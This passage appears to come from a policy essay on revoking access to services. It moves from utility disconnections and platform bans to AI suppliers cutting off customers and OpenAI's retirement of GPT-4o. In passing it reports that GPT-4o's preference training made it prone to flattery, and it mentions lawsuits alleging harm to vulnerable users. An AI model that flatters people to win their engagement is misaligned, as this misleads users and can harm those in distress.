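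Utilities sent about seven final notices for every electricity disconnection. Some recipients had presumably just forgotten to pay, but the ratio suggests that utilities collect far more money by threatening to disconnect customers than by disconnecting them.

Disconnection rates vary widely by state. Texas has about 9% of the country's electricity customers but had 22.5% of the disconnections, according to The Texas Tribune. Experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attribute high rates in the South to poverty, rising prices, long hot summers and weak consumer protection. These causes tend to occur together, so comparing states cannot show how much the legal rules matter.

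*The Incidence of Extreme Economic Stress* (Cicala 2021) used monthly records covering 5 million customers in Illinois. In 2018 and 2019, customers in Black and Hispanic zip codes were about four times as likely to lose their electricity for non-payment, after controlling for the distribution of income and other characteristics of each area. They were also two to three times as likely to be on deferred payment plans. This suggests that they fell behind on their bills more often, not just that companies treated them more harshly once they had. The data describe areas, so they don't show which households within an area lost power.

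Carley reports in *A Data Driven Look at Utility Disconnections* that racial disparities remain even after controlling for income, energy costs and poor housing. Differences in savings could explain part of the remaining disparity, since two families with the same income may differ greatly in their ability to get through a bad month. A disparity in the totals cannot show how much choice companies have about whom to disconnect, or whether they use it evenly.

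Information about water shutoffs is worse. Zhang, Warner and Grant (2021) report in *Water Shutoff Moratoria Lowered COVID-19 Infection and Death Across U.S. States* that no federal agency regularly tracks them. They also report that Detroit alone cut off water to more than 141,000 households over unpaid bills between 2014 and the start of the pandemic.

### Disconnection bans during the pandemic

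In 2020 many states and local governments temporarily banned utilities from disconnecting anyone. *Housing Precarity & the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Jowers, Timmins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these bans slowed the spread of COVID-19. They might have, because people without running water can't easily wash their hands, and people without power may have to stay with relatives.

The study used daily infections and deaths in 3,141 counties from 1 March to 28 November 2020. It effectively compared counties in the same state during the same week, so that statewide mask rules or increases in testing would not distort the result. It also adjusted for recent infections and for local characteristics such as age, income and race. Jowers and colleagues estimated that the local disconnection bans counties actually adopted reduced infections by 4.4% and deaths by 7.4%. In their model, a ban in every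 county from the start of March would have reduced infections by 8.7% and deaths by 14.8%.

These figures are probably too high. *Local Eviction Moratoria and the Spread of COVID-19* (Hatamyar and Parmeter, 2023) objects that Jowers and colleagues' model did not control for other local policies, and a county that banned disconnections may also have closed bars or required masks. The paper found little or no effect on cases or deaths when eviction bans ended, although it didn't test disconnection bans. The model also implies that eviction bans in every county would have cut deaths by 40.7%. That is hard to believe, since the direct effect of these bans was to keep some tenants in their homes, and it casts doubt on the utility estimates too.

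Zhang and colleagues found that infections and deaths grew more slowly in states that banned water shutoffs. They acknowledge that these bans often coincided with mask mandates, which made the two effects hard to separate. They also did not control for stay-at-home orders. The bans may well have saved lives, but neither study reliably estimates how many. If the bans did save lives, part of the harm of disconnection falls on people other than the customer, and the withdrawal loss omits that part because it counts only what the customer loses.

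The protection was easy to withdraw. Of the 34 states that banned water shutoffs in 2020, only 11 still had a ban in force at the end of the year. Most bans on disconnection also left the debt in place, as Jowers and colleagues note, so a household could owe far more when a ban ended than when it began.

### Prepayment meters

A prepayment meter stops supplying electricity or gas when its credit runs out, and starts again once the customer tops up. Running out of credit leaves the house as cold as a disconnection would, but the company doesn't have to decide to disconnect anyone, so the customer may get no final notice and no chance to dispute the bill.

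Prepayment prevents customers from running up large debts, and they can restore the supply as soon as they have the money. But it also makes disconnection less visible. In Britain, where energy companies often fit prepayment meters for customers in debt, formal disconnections have become rare. Yet Citizens Advice, a charity, estimated that 3.2 million people there ran out of credit in 2022 because they couldn't afford to top up.

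Surveys can detect this if they include a question about it. *The heat goes on*, a study of how to identify energy hardship, asked people separately whether the provider had disconnected them or they had disconnected themselves. In its national sample of 505 people, 12 said the provider had disconnected them and 3 said they had disconnected themselves, which is too few to compare the two groups.

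The law can also count it as a disconnection when a prepayment meter runs out of credit. In 1998 the English High Court ruled against water companies whose prepayment devices shut off the supply automatically, because the devices bypassed the legal procedure for disconnection. Parliament then banned companies in England and Wales from cutting off water to homes for non-payment.

### Who pays for the protections

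If a utility has to keep supplying people who don't pay, other customers usually cover the cost, because regulators normally let a utility charge enough to recover its expected costs, including bad debts. If 2% of the money billed never arrives, for example, prices have to be about 2% higher. Companies also fear that more people would stop paying if they could do so without consequences.

The City of Philadelphia made this argument in a brief filed in *Jackson*. It warned that customers who paid would face "ever-escalating gas rates", and calculated that a hearing before every disconnection would mean about 2,000 hearings each weekday. The ruling in *Memphis Light* largely avoids the need for so many hearings, since it requires a meeting only when a customer disputes the bill.

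Paying customers can fairly object to subsidising neighbours who could pay but won't, especially since many paying customers are poor themselves. Disconnecting people who can't pay is harder to justify, because it stops their debt from growing but does little to recover what they already owe. Most households in England and Wales pay their water bills without the threat of disconnection, which suggests that the threat is not essential, though water companies there can take debtors to court.

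Taxpayers could bear the cost instead. The federal Low-Income Home Energy Assistance Program spends about $4.1 billion helping people pay their bills. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Thirteen million electric shutoffs as industry posts record profits* reports that the Trump administration has proposed abolishing the program and argues that states already protect customers. But a winter ban on disconnection only postpones the bill. Gas disconnections in 2024 were lowest in December, at about 53,000, and highest in April, at about 215,000.

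### Are AI services like utilities?

Utilities have a duty to serve mainly because people need the service, one company controls it locally, and there is no good substitute. Need alone has not been enough to justify the duty. People need food even more than electricity, but a shop can usually turn a customer away without much harm because there is another one nearby. The duty is also part of a bargain in which a utility accepts regulation and often gets protection from competitors, the right to run lines across private land, and prices that cover its costs.

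AI services share these features only partly. Few people would be in physical danger a day after losing one, although someone with a disability who relies on AI to communicate might be as vulnerable as a person who relies on a medical device at home. No company has a monopoly, since several sell broadly similar services and a new competitor does not have to lay its own cables to every house.

Whether there is a good substitute depends on the user. Electricity is the same whoever supplies it, but an AI service may hold a customer's records, and the customer may have built habits and skills around it. The market works well for Ana, the translator who already knew a rival service. Ben's provider has something close to a monopoly over him, even though it has plenty of competitors. Making it easy for him to move his glossaries and client notes to another service would address part of that problem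 more directly than requiring one company to serve him forever.

AI companies also need wider grounds than utilities for cutting people off. An electricity supplier rarely has to care what its customers do with the power, but an AI provider may have good reason to cut off a customer, sometimes without warning, for using its model to commit fraud or write malware. This gives AI companies more discretion, which makes it easier to disguise a bad reason as a good one.

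A full duty to serve therefore looks premature for most AI services. The case for one would be much stronger if a single supplier came to dominate, or if people could no longer find work or see a doctor without AI. But AI companies could already adopt the modest procedure in *Memphis Light*. A company could tell customers why it is cutting them off and let them put their case to an employee with the power to reverse a mistake, before the cut-off in ordinary cases and promptly afterwards in urgent ones.

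## Removal from platforms and loss of an AI supplier

Online platforms and AI companies can usually drop a customer far more easily than a utility can. Their contracts often let them suspend an account immediately for breaking the rules, and many let them end the service for any reason after a short notice period. In most of the cases below, the customer was another company, whose users could also lose something even though they had no contract with the supplier.

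### Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, Parler reportedly had 15 million accounts, and Amazon had told it several times that users' posts violated AWS's policies. Parler didn't deny this but said it was working on the problem.

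On 6 January 2021 rioters attacked the US Capitol. Three days later AWS told Parler it would suspend the company's account at the end of the following day. Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. AWS relied on a different clause, which let it suspend a customer immediately.

In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to restore service to Parler while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein did not dismiss Parler's claims, but she found that the company had "fallen far short" of raising serious questions about their merits. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host "abusive, violent content", in a passage quoted in *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

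Parler had fewer alternatives to Amazon than the number of companies renting out servers suggested, because most of them had the same reasons to refuse it. At the time of the ruling, it was relying on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones web page (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). It came back on 15 February, five weeks after the cut-off, with a small host in Los Angeles.

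Apple and Google had removed Parler's app from their stores in the same few days in January. Apple readmitted it in May, after Parler agreed to moderate more strictly. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxic language on the network fell significantly after the rules changed, although users shared more links to questionable sources. A calmer political period may explain some of the fall, but Parler had clearly changed its rules in the direction its suppliers wanted. People who agree with the suppliers' demand may think this was a good result, but the same leverage would have worked for a worse demand.

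Parler's users lost much less than Parler did, because they could move to other platforms with almost no effort. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) cites research showing that Parler's users did not use fringe platforms any less overall after the shutdown. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) studied web and phone use and found that the shutdown made active Parler users about 11 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe network on a given day on a computer, and about 16 points more likely on a phone.

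However, losing one provider can make a person more dependent on the next. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied users of Gettr, another fringe network, and compared those banned from Twitter with similar users who still had Twitter accounts. The groups differed mainly in that the banned users were more active on Gettr and stayed longer. The study could match only verified users, who tend to be prominent, so its results are weaker evidence about ordinary users.

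### The suspension of Donald Trump's accounts

On the day of the riot, Facebook blocked President Trump from posting for 24 hours, and the next day it extended the block indefinitely. Twitter banned him permanently on 8 January. Facebook then referred its decision to the Oversight Board, a body it had created and funded to review how it moderates content.

In May 2021 the Board ruled that Facebook had been right to restrict the accounts, because Trump's posts had praised people engaged in violence. But it objected to the "indeterminate and standardless penalty of indefinite suspension". Facebook's published rules contained no such penalty, and Facebook had not said how long the suspension would last or what would end it. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that followed the company's rules. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, after which it would consider whether restoring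 him was still a risk to public safety. It let him back in early 2023.

The Board's objection was partly about fairness, but an indefinite suspension also gives the provider more leverage than a fixed one. A user has a continuing reason to please a company that can end the suspension whenever it likes, and much less reason if the term is fixed and good behaviour won't shorten it. Facebook's revised penalty removed only part of this leverage, because the company still had to decide at the end of the term whether to lift the suspension.

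Twitter's "permanent" ban was shorter. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and, without any appeal, restored Trump's account the following month after polling users.

Trump had far better options than most suspended users. He could still get press coverage, and he started his own network, Truth Social. After he won the 2024 election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension, although American courts had mostly rejected such claims.

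### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union has since given ordinary users some procedural protection. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out what must happen when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms:

- The platform must give the user specific reasons, including the facts and the rule it relied on, and say whether it used automation.
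- The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software.
- The user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, for little or no money. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind it.

Small companies are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules. Users everywhere in the EU can still go to court.

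According to the Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since 2024, and the platforms have reversed about 30% of them. The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

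Like the reversal rates in Eldridge's disability case, these figures cover only decisions that people chose to appeal, so they don't give the error rate for all decisions. Most also concern single posts, and losing a post is usually much less serious than losing an account. Still, the figures show that platforms make a very large number of mistakes that they correct on appeal.

The Act protects people less than *Goldberg v. Kelly* protected welfare recipients, because the platform can act before hearing the complaint. A shopkeeper who gets her account back after two months has still lost two months of sales, and the Act doesn't automatically compensate her for them.

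It also applies only where the platform objects to something the user has posted or done. It does not stop a company from ending a contract for commercial reasons or closing a product for everyone, as OpenAI did when it retired the model GPT-4o. How far the Act covers AI services is also unclear, because its rules concern services that store or spread what users provide, whereas a chatbot mainly generates new text.

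### Three decisions by AI suppliers

Windsurf makes a coding tool that uses AI models from several companies. In early June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all its direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for them. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

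Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, offered Google's Gemini at a discount, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and another AI company, Cognition, bought it instead. The Claude models soon returned.

At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, WIRED reported on 1 August 2025. Neither company announced a notice period. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in violation of terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI probably lost little, because it had strong models of its own.

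The most recent case concerns Cursor, a coding tool similar to Windsurf. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said this was the maximum notice under the contract, 76 days. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI also decided not to supply Cursor with future models, including one called Astra, before the shutoff.

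OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other Musk companies had broken contracts. It cited Twitter's conduct after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms.

The cut-off never took place because OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and the agreement includes stronger protections governing how the tool can use the models and their outputs.

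OpenAI therefore got better terms after threatening to leave, which suggests but does not prove that the threat gave it leverage. The companies have not published the contract, OpenAI credits technical progress by both teams, and SpaceX gained too, because it got the model that OpenAI had been withholding.

Many customers of AI companies are also their competitors, which gives the companies a motive for cutting them off that an electricity company rarely has. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both sell their own coding tools. A supplier that cuts off a competitor may have a legitimate worry about customers copying its models, but it can also gain from weakening a rival, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

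### The hold-up problem

A customer who could have chosen any of several suppliers may find it hard to leave after investing in one of them. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave an influential account of it in 1978.

Suppose two AI suppliers, A and B, sell equally good models for $100,000 a year. A small software company chooses A and spends $40,000 adapting its product to A's model. Adapting it to B's model would cost another $40,000. Before the company did this work, A could not have charged more than B. Now, if the company needs a model for one more year, A can raise its price to just under $140,000 and staying would still cost less than switching to B.

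This is a special case of the formula for withdrawal loss. B's model is as good as A's, so the value of the benefit minus the value of the fallback is zero, and the loss is the $40,000 cost of moving. That cost gives A leverage even though an equally good alternative exists.

The threat of hold-up can also do harm, even if no one carries it out. Suppose adapting the product would bring in an extra $60,000. The company gains $20,000 from the work if A keeps its price at $100,000, but loses $20,000 if A later raises it by the full $40,000. If the company expects that increase, it won't adapt the product, even though the investment is worth making at the current price.

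Companies can protect themselves by signing a long contract that fixes the price, or by adapting their product to both suppliers from the start. Competition for new customers can also help. If A and B both expect to collect an extra $40,000 later, each may offer a first-year discount of up to $40,000 to win the customer. With the full discount, the customer does no worse overall. A supplier that exploits one customer's dependence may also deter others.

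These protections work better against price rises than against other demands. A customer can bargain over a price it expects to rise, but it can hardly get a discount for a restriction nobody has thought of yet. A long contract protects a customer only as far as its termination clauses allow. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, but their contract allowed OpenAI to leave when Cursor's owner changed.

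### Does competition solve the problem?

Competition should be most likely to make revocability harmless in coding tools, because they usually let programmers choose among models from several companies, and software that sends requests to one model needs only small changes to use another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, judged OpenAI's leverage weaker than it looked, because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model it had developed with SpaceX's AI business. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

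For other products, most of the work comes after the company changes the connection. Instructions refined for one model may produce worse results with another, so the company has to test everything again. If it has fine-tuned a model, which means training the model further on the company's own examples, it can usually take the examples to a new supplier but not the resulting model. A hospital or bank may also need to repeat its security and legal checks.

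Windsurf's experience shows that competition can make a withdrawal more harmful to the company that loses its supplier. Windsurf had other models to offer after Anthropic withdrew, but programmers who preferred Claude could move to Cursor, which still had it. Being able to switch easily protected the programmers, but it also meant Windsurf stood to lose more of them.

Competition also protects a customer only if rivals are willing to take them. It didn't protect Parler, because many suppliers objected to it at the same time. AI companies could similarly share a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and for someone wrongly listed, having five suppliers would be little better than having one. A government could restrict several suppliers at once, and a US order has already shut off one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

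A company with 76 days' notice can test a replacement before it needs one, but a company with one day's notice may have to take whatever is available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more dependable fallback because the developer can't take back a copy. But a customer without suitable computers has to rent them, and the owner can withdraw access to the computers.

Even when competition gives customers a good alternative supplier, it doesn't entitle them to an explanation for being cut off or a chance to appeal, though a supplier may offer these to attract customers.

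### The EU's switching rules

Making it easier and cheaper to switch providers can make competition more effective. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, does this for cloud computing and related services, which probably include many AI services. Customers who want to switch have to give at most two months' notice. The provider must then help complete the move, normally within 30 days, and keep the customer's data available for at least another 30. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

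Such rules can help even customers who never switch. If they cut the switching cost in the earlier example from $40,000 to $15,000, supplier A could extract at most $15,000. But the Data Act mainly covers moving the customer's data and the help a provider must give. It doesn't cover the cost of rewriting instructions or retesting a product, which may be most of an AI customer's switching cost.

Free switching would also leave Ben, the translator who depended heavily on his AI service, with most of his loss. Only 10 of the 90 he lost on withdrawal came from moving to another service, and the other 80 came from having a poor fallback. His loss would fall to 80, or somewhat less if a rival could make good use of his glossaries. He would still need a service that covered his languages.

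Europe's switching rules are also limited because, as Constantin pointed out, they protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off. The Data Act did not give Cursor a right to keep buying OpenAI's models.

### The WhatsApp order

Competition law does occasionally give a company that right. Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT and other AI assistants through WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would ban general-purpose assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January, leaving only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI. Microsoft warned people using its Copilot assistant on WhatsApp that their conversations would not carry over to its other apps.

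In March Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to a ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms in force before the October announcement. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), such an order requires both an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

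The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Ribera argued that without it, assistants might disappear from the market before the Commission could reach a decision. But the order came almost five months after the ban took effect, which is a long time for a start-up that reached most of its users through WhatsApp.

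Meta said it would appeal. It objected that the order let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a product for free while many European businesses paid for it, as Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The objection has some force, because a utility's duty to serve normally comes with a right to charge enough to cover its costs, and the order doesn't set such a price. But Meta had provided access on these terms until it decided to exclude its rivals. In the full decision, which MLex summarised in *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

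The Commission could intervene because it found that Meta appeared to dominate messaging in Europe and had used that position to favour its own assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and with several other suppliers, so Windsurf or Cursor would have found it much harder to show that either was dominant. But the hold-up problem does not require dominance. In the earlier example, supplier A could extract $40,000 from its customer even though B sold an equally good model at the original price.

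The order also protects competition between assistants more than it protects their users. Someone who relies on an assistant through WhatsApp can benefit from Meta having to allow it on the platform, but the company that runs the assistant can still close her account or leave WhatsApp.

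## The retirement of GPT-4o

An AI company can withdraw a benefit from all its users at once without closing their accounts. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. When the company retired it, subscribers kept their accounts and saved conversations and could use a newer model instead. Thousands of people still protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o.

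### Two removals in six months

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. There was no notice period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Old conversations opened in the closest GPT-5 model. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

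The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the Plus plan, and by 12 August all paying users had it. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a similar promise in an interview reported in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. He said OpenAI would warn users "just like we do in the API", the interface developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

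OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o to the free plan, so anyone who had used it for free had to pay at least $20 a month to use it again. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this, but a company that withdraws a free benefit and then sells it back will collect money from the people who miss it most.

In September OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional messages to other models, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. It had announced the plan on 2 September, and Willison (2025) reproduced Turley's statement explaining it. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but The Decoder reported that it did not notify them when the model changed. A subscriber could therefore lose GPT-4o in the conversations where she valued it most, even though she could still select it.

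Altman said in October that GPT-4o would remain available to paying adults, at least for now. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the decision on 29 January. Business and education customers could still use it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

### Was the successor a substitute?

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from everyone and asked for nothing in exchange for keeping it, so the retirement gave the company little leverage over any individual. When a company closes one customer's account, it can press that customer for something in return, and the customer can dispute the facts. GPT-4o's users weren't accused of anything, so a hearing would have had nothing to examine. The dispute was about the quality of the newer models. OpenAI thought they were at least as good, in which case users lost only the time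 it took to get used to them, but the protesters thought they were much worse.

Both could be right about different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth 5 more than the old one to 999 users and 90 less to one. The average gain is 4.9, so a company that looks only at averages will see no problem.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems, five times each, with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had a language model score the replies out of 10. Empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41 for GPT-4o) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a scenario about a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for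 crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

These results are evidence against the claim that the newer models were colder in general. They are weak evidence about the experience of someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year, because the scripted users had no history with any model. GPT-5-mini was also one of the smaller models of its generation, and paying users could choose a larger one.

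### What the protesters wrote

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 public posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, only 2.32% were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them. Yet among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28.18% cited the lack of an equivalent. Wu concludes that the protesters doubted whether anything could replace the model, and were less concerned with how to manage a replacement.

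The two percentages have different bases, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Posts that cited the lack of an equivalent made up about 11% of all classified posts. People who had found a good alternative had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag that demanded the old model. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so the study describes active protesters rather than GPT-4o's users in general.

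Its classifications are only partly tested. On a sample of 200 posts, a human coder and the majority vote of five language models agreed well about which ones cited the lack of an equivalent, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Wu had not yet tested the classification by main topic, which produced the 2.32%, in this way.

Wu also counted what people asked for. In 46% of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. They asked for a fairer transition in about 12%, and for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%.

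Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers only the first protest, examining 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence, such as reliance on GPT-4o at work, about 27% expressed attachment to it as a friend or companion, and about 6% expressed both.

Longer notice would help with practical dependence, since a business could use the time to test another model and rewrite its instructions. It would help less with attachment, because the successor would still be a different companion, even if notice gave users what one of them wished for, "a chance to say goodbye".

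Lai also found that 28% of posts complaining about a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. This difference may partly reflect how the categories were defined, because someone who writes that OpenAI took away her choice is already close to claiming a right.

The share of people who express attachment varies widely with the group sampled. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found expressions of attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English posts from the first two days. These percentages don't show how many ChatGPT users were attached to the model.

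### OpenAI's reasons

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that its newer models supported creative work better and gave users more control over warmth and tone. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives a related reason for retiring its own models: it needs the computing capacity for new ones.

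OpenAI had another reason that it did not announce. Officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. OpenAI had trained updates to the model on users' preferences between pairs of answers, which helped make it both engaging and prone to flattery. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone.

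The usage figure is the easiest of these reasons to challenge. To Vima notes that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had also made the model harder to use by requiring people to pay for it and select it from a submenu for every new chat.

The argument from cost is stronger, but OpenAI kept offering versions of GPT-4o to developers after February, so it still bore some of the cost of running the model. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* observed that OpenAI already served roughly a hundred models to developers. However, developers pay for what they use, while ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee, so OpenAI may have earned less from keeping the model in ChatGPT.

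If GPT-4o was as harmful as the lawsuits allege, safety is the best reason for retiring it. Many users reply that it helped them, including Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who credits it with talking him out of suicide. Neither his experience nor the lawsuits can establish whether the model helped more people than it harmed. But Altman had said publicly that it harmed some users, so OpenAI could have given this as a reason in January and let people respond. *Goldberg v. Kelly* entitles welfare recipients to detailed reasons because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the basis for it.

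VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports another argument, that the protest was evidence of the problem because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. Attachment can distort someone's judgement, but if every complaint is treated as evidence of that distortion, users cannot show that they have a good reason to complain. Evidence about how they fared after losing the model would be a better test.

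### What the protest achieved

The first protest succeeded within a day, but the second failed, although more than 20,000 people signed petitions. Users had no right to the model in either August or February, and without such a right, the success of a protest depends largely on how much trouble users can cause the company. In August, the removal affected far more people, and OpenAI had just launched a product that it needed them to like. By January, most had moved to newer models, so the company had less to lose if the rest cancelled.

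Altman had also said in August that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed available. Users could try to save the model by continuing to choose it, but OpenAI controlled the price, the model menu and the default, which all affected how many people chose it.

The protest still won paying users another six months with GPT-4o, and OpenAI says their feedback shaped the personality of its later models. Altman's promise of "plenty" of notice helped them less, because he had not said how long that meant and it turned out to be about two weeks. Developers got much longer, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

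| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | Notice |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| Latest ChatGPT version, for developers, February 2026 | 91 days |
| Original version, for developers, October 2026 | 184 days |

A right to keep using GPT-4o indefinitely would have gone too far, because it would have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing a model it had come to consider dangerous. A lawyer for some of the people suing the company thinks it should have withdrawn the model sooner. A right to a fixed notice period and an honest explanation, with an exception for urgent risks, would have been much easier to justify.

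### Notice periods and preserved models

OpenAI now promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks. The company can act faster for safety or legal compliance. These minimums do not apply to ChatGPT, although OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which large organisations and educational institutions can use some older models. The best protection therefore often goes to the customers with the most money and technical skill to cope without it.

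Anthropic made a different kind of promise in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, pledging to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that retiring models is wrong because it is wholly or partly irreversible. Keeping the weights answers part of this objection, since Anthropic could make an old model available again.

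But users cannot talk to a model that exists only in storage. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it on 5 January 2026, which The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes as an exception to the company's usual practice. The promise to preserve weights does not entitle users to the same access to other models.

### Do developers owe users continuity?

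*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) argues that they sometimes do. It raises the problem of material dependence, where leaving an assistant would cause practical problems as well as emotional difficulty. In one example, a visually impaired person decides not to join a support programme because her assistant already helps her find her way around the city. If the developer then discontinues the assistant, she has neither form of support, so relying on the assistant has left her with a worse fallback.

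Gabriel and colleagues compare the developer's position to that of doctors and therapists, who have a duty of care towards people who depend on them. They do not claim that the same professional rules apply, but they think a developer should take responsibility for the needs its assistant has come to meet, and should reduce the harm if it has to end the service. The developer may still end the service if it manages the ending well, just as a therapist may retire but shouldn't disappear in the middle of a patient's treatment.

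The argument applies most clearly to a company that encourages people to depend on it. It is weaker where users form an attachment that the company neither sought nor could have foreseen. OpenAI falls between these cases. It sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, but it trained GPT-4o on what users liked, and the model's appeal helped the service grow. By August 2025, OpenAI knew that many people were attached to GPT-4o.

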